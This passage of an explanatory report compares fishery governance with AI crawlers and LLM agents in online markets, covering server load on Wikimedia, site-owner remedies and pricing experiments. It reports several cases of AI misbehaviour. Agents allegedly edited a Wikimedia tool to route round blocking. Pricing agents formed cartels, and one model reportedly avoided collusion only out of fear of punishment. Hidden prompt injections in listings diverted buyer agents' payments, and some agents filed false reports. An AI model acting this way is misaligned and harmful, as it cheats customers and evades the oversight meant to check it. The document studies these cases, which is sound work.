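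| One user's request | ChatGPT-User | Fetches a page when somebody asks the chatbot to read it |

A training crawler may try to collect every page on a site, but it can wait, or use a bulk download if the site offers one. An agent working for one user needs a particular page immediately, often one the user would otherwise have opened.

Fetching pages for individual users can generate more traffic than bulk crawling. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded traffic to 36 websites at their university over 40 days. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request, made 3,029 visits and downloaded 0.98 GB, while the company's bulk crawler, GPTBot, made 1,225 visits and downloaded 0.25 GB. A site that caps each company's total traffic could turn away many individual users along with the bulk crawler.

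### The load on servers

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published some of the most detailed figures. Its staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because programs were collecting images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve.

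The difference comes from which pages people and bots request. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers and serves rarely read pages from a central one, which costs more. People tend to read the same pages, while crawlers fetch everything, including rarely read pages. On these figures, a bot's page view produces about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

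Crawlers also use up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of one of his debates, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Its network normally copes with such surges, but crawlers had already raised the everyday load. Some of that load is duplication. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 slide deck, notes that several teams in one firm may collect the same data.

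Small sites have less capacity to absorb crawler traffic. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research project whose modest server was receiving about a million requests a day, or 12 a second, by the end of September 2025. The server slowed down, timed out and needed restarting. The project's software keeps a page for every old version of an entry and for comparisons between versions, so if 1,000 entries each have 20 versions, a crawler that follows every link may find 39,000 pages.

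*AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (Techdirt, 2025) reports similar trouble at open-source software projects, including the code-hosting site SourceHut. LWN, a news site about Linux, said the traffic resembled a deliberate attack and slowed its site for everyone (*AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, heise online).

Visits from AI bots have kept growing, rising by more than 60% in a year according to data from the firm 51Degrees, cited in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026). Wikimedia has not estimated the financial cost of its share of the problem, but it wants to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers in 2026–27, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026).

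### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, scrapers overloaded the public query service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. At the worst point, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026).

The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), explains why the outage lasted four days. The engineers used a sample of one in 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites to decide whom to limit, and the sample missed a scraper. On 11 May they found the scraper in the query service's own logs and limited it, and timeouts returned to normal.

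Counting requests can hide a heavy user. A scraper that sends 1,280 queries, each taking a minute to process, would use about 21 hours of processor time. In a log that samples one request in 128, it would appear only about ten times among a huge number of ordinary page views.

In October, Wikimedia said that "rogue" OpenAI agents had visited millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries, and that this might have contributed to the outage. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity (Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026)). Wikimedia has not said whether the scraper its engineers missed belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI's part in the outage remains uncertain.

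The agents also edited a Wikimedia citation tool. Novaknown reports that Wikimedia believes the edits were meant to turn the tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. If that had worked, those sites would have seen requests from Wikimedia and could not have blocked the agents without also blocking Wikimedia.

### Publishers closing their pages

Crawlers can also deplete the supply of open pages by prompting publishers to close their sites to them. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, was the first to measure this across the websites behind widely used training datasets. Restrictions on AI crawlers were almost non-existent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in those datasets, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI systems for access.

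Later studies, reviewed by Mehri and colleagues, found that popular sites added restrictions more slowly after the first surge, and that a small but growing number of sites invited AI crawlers. Reputable news sites restricted crawlers far more often than sites that spread misinformation, which could lower the quality of the data that crawlers can still collect. If 60 of 100 reliable sites block crawlers but only 10 of 100 unreliable ones do, the reliable share of the sites still open to crawlers falls from 50% to 31%.

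Companies that want people to find their websites have little reason to block crawlers. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the crawler rules of 569 start-up companies' websites and found that 18 blocked at least one training crawler and 3 blocked an AI search crawler. These figures don't cover newspapers, whose product is the content of their pages.

There is less evidence that people have stopped publishing, and most of it concerns lost visitors. The Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it did not. The searches that produce summaries may differ from the rest, so the summaries may not have caused the whole gap. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's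 summaries cut search visits to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes that measure.

The two results could both be right, because a summary that halves clicks but appears in a tenth of searches would lower total clicks by 5%. Even a small loss could matter to Wikipedia in the long run, because the Wikimedia Foundation depends on readers to become editors and donors. The Foundation's draft 2026–27 plan gives figures of about 1.5 billion monthly readers and 273,000 editors. If editors fell in proportion to readers, losing a tenth of the readers would leave Wikipedia with about 27,000 fewer editors.

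A crawler's operator bears little of this loss. If one crawler causes trouble, a site owner may restrict all crawlers, so the operator responsible shares the loss with every other operator, much as the owner of the forty-first boat shared the loss from a smaller stock with the other boat owners.

### How site owners can limit crawlers

The remedies below are listed roughly from weakest to most ambitious. In all of them, owners set limits for their own sites or group, and nobody sets a total limit for the web.

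| Remedy | Who sets the limit | Who can be excluded | Who checks | Fishery counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | Site owner | Nobody | The owner, by reading logs | Voluntary restraint |
| Blocking or proof of work | Site owner or network company | Visitors who look like bots or fail the test | The server | TURF that its holders guard |
| Signed identity | Site owner | Crawlers without an accepted signature | The server | Boat registration |
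| Payment per crawl | Site owner, through a price | Crawlers that don't pay | Payment company | Pacific fishing days |
| Machine-readable licence | Publisher | Nobody, without blocking or a court | Publisher | Written rules without patrols |
| Collective deal | Group of publishers | Companies without a deal, if members block them | The group | Nauru Agreement |

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that particular crawlers should avoid. Kim and colleagues put three increasingly strict versions of the file on one busy site, for two weeks each, and found that crawlers obeyed less as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that help websites rank higher in search results obeyed most, search engines' crawlers were among those that obeyed least, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between. AI search crawlers rarely opened the file.

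Some of the compliance with mild rules may be accidental. For example, a crawler that visits once an hour satisfies a rule to wait 30 seconds between pages even if it never reads the rule. Violations may also be attributed to the wrong crawler, because impostors sometimes use a compliant crawler's name.

An earlier test was more encouraging. Seven AI crawlers visited the test site, and the six whose companies had promised to obey robots.txt did so. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its owner, ByteDance, had made no such promise. A public promise gives a known company something to lose, but many crawlers don't give a name, unlike the 130 that Kim and colleagues studied. Like the appeals to conscience that Hardin discussed, robots.txt mainly restrains companies that are willing to comply.

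### Blocking and proof of work

A server can block a crawler based on its name, internet address or behaviour, but the crawler's operator can easily change the name and address. Scrapers increasingly send their requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse*. Wikimedia had to recount its 2025 visitors after bots posing as people inflated the figures (heise online's *Wikipedia*).

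Puzzles meant to tell people from programs no longer work well, because AI can solve them. A proof-of-work check treats people and programs the same, requiring each visitor's computer to complete a calculation before the page loads. This takes little computing power for one page but more for millions.

Suppose each page takes one second of calculation. Someone who reads 20 pages waits 20 seconds in total, while a crawler collecting a million pages needs 278 hours of processor time, which costs only about $11 at 4 cents an hour. The check may stop simple scrapers and slow the others, but it won't deter a company that values the data at more than that. Making the calculation harder also means longer waits for readers with old phones.

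### Harmless visitors who get blocked

Emergency blocks are especially crude. Novaknown reports that in January 2026 scrapers took the Wikidata query service down completely, and an engineer's hasty block also rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour. Identifying oneself doesn't always prevent a block. A company that kept a synchronised copy of Wikidata complained that Wikimedia had blocked it even though it gave its name and contact address, as the rules required (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*).

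Many small users can also look like one heavy user when their requests pass through a shared service. OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning up data, and about three-quarters of its traffic to Wikidata passes through one shared matching service. In early 2026, while Wikimedia was introducing new limits, that service began returning errors and incomplete results. *Wikidata rate limiting and reconciliation service* (Magdinier, 2026) does not say that the limits caused the failure, but says the service needs changes to comply with them.

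Researchers and archives lose access when website owners can't block one use of a copy without blocking the others. Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives much of the web for anyone to use, including AI companies. Of the 18 start-ups that blocked a training crawler, 13 blocked Common Crawl's and 11 blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Those 13 also blocked researchers who rely on the archive.

### Signed crawler identity

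Any crawler can identify itself by a trusted crawler's name, but digital signatures would let websites detect this. In schemes such as Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching key that the operator has published. A site could then admit a research archive's crawler and refuse an impostor that uses its name.

Signatures work only if bots gain something by being recognised. Wikimedia created such an advantage in March 2026, though it used ordinary logins and declared names instead of signatures. About a third of requests to its data interfaces came from unidentified programs. It gave these programs a low request limit, gave identified ones a higher limit, and exempted bots that its volunteer communities had approved (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026)).

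Signatures don't solve the problem of split accounts, because an operator that loses its good reputation can create another key. Sites can reduce the problem by giving new identities little access until they have a record of good conduct.

### Paying for access

Wikimedia already sells fast, high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* reports that Wikimedia has not disclosed what they pay. Customers pay for speed and volume, since anyone may reuse the articles for free.

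Scraping continues even when a site offers better ways to get its content, so a paid service also needs limits on free scraping. In a discussion below the article she wrote with colleagues, Birgit Mueller said that bots were scraping even content available through Enterprise or free bulk downloads, and that companies probably prefer one tool that works on every site.

Those limits worry people who have other reasons to copy Wikimedia's content. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, and that its rules from April 2025 capped downloads at 25 megabits a second. At that speed, a full copy would take almost six years if the 144 million files average 4 megabytes each. Being able to copy everything and start a rival site is one of the volunteers' main protections against bad management. *Mining the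 commons* says the paid deals can look like cost recovery but also come close to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared land for private profit. Enclosure will be the better description if free copying becomes impractical.

Payment per crawl extends the idea to any website. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many sites, began testing a system that lets site owners set a price and sends a payment notice instead of the page to any crawler that doesn't pay. Like a Pacific fishing day, a crawl can vary widely in value to the buyer. One fetch may answer a single question or supply a copy that a company uses to train models for years.

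Most owners are also in a weaker position than the tuna states. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare says small sites must either allow AI training or lose visibility. Fishing companies needed the islands' waters, but crawler operators may need a small site less than its owner needs them.

### Licences and collective deals

A machine-readable licence lets an owner state terms that a program can read, such as permission for search but not training. Really Simple Licensing, a format introduced in 2025, also lets the owner set a price. Cloudflare designed another format, the Content-Signal line in robots.txt, which Mehri and colleagues found on 26 of the 569 start-up sites in their sample (4.6%). Neither format blocks crawlers. A written licence may help an owner in court, but the owner must first discover who took the pages.

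Publishers who bargain separately can undercut one another. If ten sites carry the same news at one cent a page, a site that drops its price to half a cent makes the sale, because a crawler needs only one copy. The others then have a reason to go lower. A group of publishers could agree on a minimum price, as the tuna states did. The RSL Collective, set up alongside Really Simple Licensing, offers to negotiate for its members as music-rights societies do for songwriters.

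Such a group can hold its price only if members block AI companies that haven't paid and those companies can't get the same information elsewhere. Publishers of original reporting or specialised data are most likely to manage this. If thousands of sites repeat a fact, an AI company can get it from one outside the group, and every publisher that stays outside gains visitors from those that joined.

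## Online markets used by AI agents

The Pacific tuna states' agreement on a minimum price also conserved fish, but in most online markets, sellers who hold back supply raise prices for customers without conserving anything.

### When restraint becomes a cartel

Suppose two sellers buy bottled drinks for $1 each. Customers buy 100 bottles a day if the lowest price is $1.50 and 80 if it is $2. They choose the cheaper seller and split evenly when the prices match. The table shows one seller's daily profit.

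| Its own price | Rival charges $1.50 | Rival charges $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $25 | $50 |
| $2 | $0 | $40 |

Both sellers do better if both charge $2, just as GovSim's fishermen all do better if each takes 10 tons instead of 12. But each seller is tempted to undercut the other by charging $1.50, which raises its profit from $40 to $50. If the rival matches the cut the next day, both earn only $25 from then on. A seller that expects this has a reason to keep its price at $2.

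The sellers together earn $30 a day more at $2 a bottle than at $1.50. Their customers pay $40 more for the 80 bottles they still buy, and go without 20 that they would have bought at the lower price. Those unsold bottles don't add to future supply the way fish left in a lake can by reproducing.

Competition law generally forbids such agreements. The Cato Institute's *conservation cartels* describes how American authorities used that law to prosecute fishers who had organised to control their catches. The institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that one such group might have saved the sardines off Monterey, California, but concedes that a changing environment might have made the collapse inevitable. Congress passed an exemption for fishing cooperatives in 1934. The U.S. Code's *Fishing industry; associations authorized* (2000) lets fishers catch, process and market their products together.

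### Pricing agents that were never told to collude

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether LLM agents would do this by themselves. Two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave written plans for its next round. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation.

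Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers ran 21 games with each of two sets of instructions. One set told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first set, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's. With the second set, the price averaged 1.69. When the researchers repeated the games with the first set in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, the price averaged 1.79, so the result also holds for a newer model.

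Plans to avoid a price war seem to be part of the reason the agents set high prices. Fish and colleagues reset finished games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. These changes are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so other causes probably matter too.

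When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no. A seller could therefore ask the same question, be reassured and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

### Do more sellers or different models prevent it?

Real sellers differ in their aims, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that such differences often break up collusion. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and instructed "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit.

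| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents set competitive prices. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the agents' prices hardly changed. The effect of such instructions may therefore depend on the model or the wording.

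Having several sellers isn't a reliable safeguard either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four companies, run with little or no reasoning. When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Sellers running on GPT-5 nano captured none of it, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers.

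Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini started with a high price and others followed. Its rivals then charged a few cents less and earned more than it did. Only the market with one seller from each company was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

All this evidence comes from simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that little public data exists on LLM pricing because firms started using it only recently. The closest field evidence, which both papers cite, concerns older pricing software at German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

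### Agents that can write to one another

Communication reduced overfishing in GovSim, but it also makes cartels easier to form. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has agents run competing vending machines in a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), the drinks cost $1.50 each and the agreed minimum was $2.15, but GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14 to try to take its rivals' customers.

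That cartel had the same weakness as any unenforced fishing agreement, which in this case benefited customers. Other models colluded more persistently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, declined to collude, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes this to fear of punishment, not ethical objections. An agent with that motive might collude if it thought nobody was checking.

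### Warnings, charges and new competitors

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the two-seller game with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker collusion than with GPT-4. He then tried three remedies. The table shows the results for the instructions that had produced the higher prices, on a scale where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price.

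| Remedy | Average price on this scale |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 24% |
| A charge that grows with sustained high prices | 8% |
| A third seller with random prices | −37% |

The third seller chose prices around the old competitive level. Its presence lowered the competitive price, and Garra adjusted the scale for this, but the two agents still charged less than the new benchmark. He ran only seven games for each remedy with one model, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested LLM firms that chose how much to produce, and its results agree with those for Garra's first two remedies. Lee reports that outside enforcement reduced the firms' collusion, while a ban written into the prompt did not.

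### Agents as buyers

Buyers can use agents too, which might make markets more competitive because an agent can compare far more offers than a person can. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested this in a simulated market where agents for 100 customers looked for meals among 300 restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer might want particular dishes, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched, asked restaurants for details, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase by how much the customer valued it, minus the price. They valued a meal at zero if it lacked anything the customer had asked for.

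When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few restaurants, often unsuitable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more restaurants but did not choose better.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. They chose the first of three offers 60–100% of the time and the third hardly ever, which gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $10 after five. An agent that takes the first offer overpays by $2, and both restaurants learn to spend money on speed instead of on better or cheaper food.

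This resembles the race to fish. A marketplace could slow the race by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them all at once. There is some reason to expect this to work, because the stronger models were influenced by the order in which offers arrived but showed little preference for restaurants listed first in search results.

Some restaurants in the experiment made false claims about awards or reviews, or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest restaurant. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

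Buyers are especially vulnerable when they can't judge what they need, as with car repairs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested such a market with GPT-5.1 and found that sellers got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds, because the buyers' agents paid attention mostly to price. Low prices are therefore poor evidence that such a market is working well.

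A simulation can also produce precise figures for a market that its agents never acted out. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that buyer protections created value only if sellers behaved in one particular harmful way. Otherwise, the protections could just move money between buyers and sellers, or do harm.

Agents have traded real goods on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (December 2025), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for employees at one of the company's offices, with $100 each to spend, and completed 186 deals. But colleagues who expect to see one another again have less reason to cheat than strangers do.

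### A shared pool of music royalties

Streaming royalties are closer to a fishery, because many users draw on one limited sum. In the simplest system, a music service sets aside part of its income each month and divides it among tracks by number of plays. If $1,000 is available for 100,000 plays, each play earns one cent. If 2,000 of those plays are fake, the people behind them take $20 that belongs to other musicians. The pool refills the next month, like a pool of computing credits.

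AI makes this fraud easier because tracks are almost free to produce. A million fake plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 100 fake plays of each of 10,000 songs are harder to notice. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for 1–3% of plays, but up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks received 2% of all plays and 85% of these were fake, fake plays of AI tracks would make up 1.7% of all plays.

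People using AI tools do much of this, rather than autonomous agents. But an agent's operator would have the same incentive, and an agent could upload tracks and play them around the clock.

Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated music, so it doesn't have to rely on what uploaders declare. It labels the tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations and staff-made playlists. They still appear in search results, but Deezer plans to let listeners hide them there too. It separately looks for fake plays of any track and pays no royalties on them. Since July 2026 it has also removed AI tracks that are linked to fake plays or that nobody has heard for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

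The label and the fraud check address different problems, because an AI track with real listeners involves no fraud and a human recording can have fake plays. Leaving AI tracks out of recommendations protects other musicians' share of the pool, but it penalises honest people who use AI. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large and that the software works.

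Listeners can't do this checking themselves. In Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data showed that 57% of people had some.

### Which fishery tools suit a market

Limits on entry can protect a royalty pool. Suppose someone uploads 10,000 tracks and earns $2 from fake plays of each. A fee of $5 per track would turn a $20,000 profit into a $30,000 loss, while a band with a 12-song album would pay $60. The fee would also deter some amateurs whose songs earn nothing. But limiting entry would be a mistake where sellers compete on price. Garra's third seller lowered prices more than any other remedy, and existing sellers would welcome a rule that kept such competitors out.

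Independent measurement suits both fisheries and online markets, but who sees the results matters. Fishers find it easier to keep a useful agreement when they can see one another's catches, but the same openness about prices makes harmful agreements between sellers easier to keep. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, limiting one seller's access to its rival's past prices cut the excess from 22% to 7%. A marketplace can give detailed records to a competition authority but not to every seller's agent, though customers still need to see current prices.

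Catch shares are dangerous if they divide customers among sellers. A seller with a guaranteed 40% of sales has no reason to offer a better price, even if it can sell that share to a competitor. LLM agents can reach such a division without a formal scheme. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which two firms sold the same two products, and each gradually withdrew from the one its rival could make more cheaply.

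The most dangerous tool to borrow from fisheries governance is an agreement among users to limit their own use. Even a sensible agreement, such as a cap on how many messages sellers send each buyer, gives competitors' agents a channel for discussing prices. The marketplace can set the cap itself and enforce it on every account, so that sellers' agents never need to negotiate.

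## Which fishery findings hold for LLM agents

The fishery cases led to five predictions about LLM agents. No evidence on agents clearly contradicts any of them, but few experiments have tested them directly. The best-supported prediction is that a group's own rules work only if the group can exclude outsiders and an authority enforces the rules.

### Shares and limits

Catch shares should stop agents from rushing to use a resource, but they should protect the resource only if the total limit is sound and enforced. No experiment has given agents secure shares, so nobody knows whether shares would stop the rush or what would happen if the total limit were too high.

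When GPT-5 agents shared a pool of money, the pool always survived if the most powerful agent had a personal limit and never survived if that agent had none. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) added contracts to GovSim, which let agents agree on catch caps and other rules. In some runs, a program enforced the agreement. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch, and they reduced it when the fish grew at a fixed rate. Agents often set caps far below what the lake could replace, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient.

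Canada set its cod limit too high and these agents set theirs too low, and enforcement could not correct either mistake.

### Self-reported use

New Zealand's experience suggests that agents or operators who report their own use, and pay for overuse, will underreport it until someone else measures it. GovSim can't test this because its scripted mayor announces the true catches. It could with a small change: each agent would report its own catch and pay a charge above some limit, while the program kept the true figure.

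Markets provide only indirect evidence about misreporting. GPT-5.1 sellers defrauded buyers in a simulated market, and people have used AI-generated music to collect royalties on fake plays. Agents and the people behind them evidently mislead others when they gain from it, but whether they report too much or too little depends on how the report is used. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent competing for a shared resource may exaggerate its need. If the agent's operator had to pay for reported use, the same motive would lead the agent to report too little.

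### Success rates and published restrictions

Agents that can seek out what remains of a resource can keep succeeding as it shrinks, so managers who judge the resource by users' success will probably set limits too high. GovSim's agents know the exact stock, so the game can't test this either. The mistake is most likely on the open web. The researchers who documented publishers closing their sites to crawlers avoided it by reading the sites' restrictions instead of relying on what crawlers could still collect. There is no evidence yet that anyone has set a limit too high for this reason.

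Peru's fishing closures suggest that a published restriction can also attract agents to what it protects. Crawlers obeyed strict robots.txt files less than mild ones, but that doesn't show that the files attracted them to the listed pages. A researcher could test this by creating the same unlinked page on 200 websites, listing it in robots.txt on half of them, and comparing visits between the two groups.

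Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger automatic slowdowns of a shared service, so that agents can't exploit them. They offer this as a precaution and did not test how agents respond to published thresholds.

### Rules that agents make themselves

In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a vote that returned a greedy outsider's catch protected the fishery, while objections from the other agents mostly failed to. Expelling the outsider worked less well than the vote, so the power to exclude may not be enough if a group uses it late. Agents can also abuse that power. Ye and Steinhardt found that some agents filed false reports against competitors.

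*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes an older result from Harvest, a game in which agents learn by experience to collect apples that regrow. The agents first picked almost all the apples, then learned to use a beam that temporarily removed competitors. The apples recovered because fewer agents were picking them, not because the remaining agents had learned restraint.

In most of these games, the software carries out every decision, so the agents have a perfectly reliable outside authority, which Chile's fishers lacked. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested what happens when the authority is biased. Agents from three organisations shared a simulated town, and one organisation hosted the system that enforced the rules. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against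 innocent agents. The other agents kept filing complaints, and none proposed removing an agent of the host's organisation.

When every organisation checked the records for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the researchers had designed the record system, and all the agents ran on a Grok model, so an independent test with other models would be useful. Researchers also need to test whether the arrival of outsiders leads a group's original members to break their own rules, as it did at Puerto Peñasco.

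### Separate providers

The prediction that separate providers will together allocate more than an agreed total has not been tested. No simulation has included several authorities that grant access to one resource. GitHub's caps on individual customers probably add up to more than its capacity, but GitHub sets them all and expects most customers not to reach them. On the web, each site sets its own limits, but nobody has agreed on a total.

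The related prediction about units has better support. GitHub replaced Copilot's request allowance with charges for tokens, and Wikimedia's engineers missed a heavy user of Wikidata when they sampled requests.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and can open extra accounts to get more than its share, as in shared computing. Agents' shares therefore have to belong to operators with verified identities.

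Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents can each safely take 10 tons from GovSim's lake, and each typically misjudges that amount by 2 tons. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the group's catch is typically off by about 4.5 tons. If all five make the same error, the catch is off by 10 tons, and overfishing by that much every month would empty the lake in the third month.

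Yuan and colleagues asked two copies of one model to collect a set of balls, with exactly one copy choosing each ball. With randomness turned off, the copies kept choosing the same balls and never finished, even when one was labelled the leader and the other the follower. Randomness helps only partly. If five agents each choose one of ten servers at random, the chance that they all choose different ones is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%. A rule that assigns servers by agent number avoids the problem, and identical agents may find it easy to follow.

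Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

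*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such comparisons depend on how much agreement one expects by chance. Suppose two models each independently get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of both. They will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time, although a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts 50%. Counting only shared wrong answers avoids some of this problem, but both models could still choose the same wrong answer because it looks plausible.

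### Instructions, memory and speed

Fishing communities take years to form habits, but an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight. When the lake could not feed everyone in Rehm's voting tests, adding one sentence greatly changed agents' willingness to accept their own removal. When fish were plentiful, the same additions changed the result by less than 9 percentage points, so tests with a plentiful resource may be a poor guide to how agents behave in a shortage.

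Agents don't follow incentives as reliably as fishers do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested a Qwen model in scenarios where the payoffs favoured clean production. When the prompt described the characters' motives, the model reached a stable outcome, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own choice, in 96% of cases. When the prompt gave the payoff figures instead, this fell to 17%. A price or penalty that works on one version of an agent may therefore fail after its operator edits the prompt.

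New instructions may also fail to reach the agent in time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

A warning is useless if an agent forgets it before the next task, but remembering it may not be enough. The agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* had memory, yet an agent that reoffended after a penalty typically did so one in-game hour later. Most of these repeat crimes came from a single agent whose prompt encouraged it to commit crimes. For such an agent, withdrawing access should work better than a warning.

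Agents can also exhaust a resource before people have time to respond. If 1,000 agents each use 10 credits a minute, they empty a pool of 100,000 credits in ten minutes, and a manager who checks every hour will usually be too late. Willis and colleagues argue that people can't approve decisions made this quickly but can inspect an agent's overall strategy beforehand. Members of a group can still meet to choose a limit, as fishers do, but software has to apply it.

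### Complete records within one system

Fisheries authorities pay for observers and cameras, while the host of a digital service can record every action. When victims in *Guardrails Between Agents* could file reports from anywhere, signed records proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. However, crime stayed at its original level when every action had a signed record but nothing used the records to enforce a rule.

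Reid and colleagues explain that each company's logs cover only its own side of an interaction, and that investigators can't join those logs without shared identities and record-keeping. New Zealand's problem of missing reports should therefore be easy to avoid within one company's service and much harder across several.

### Who gains from a healthy resource?

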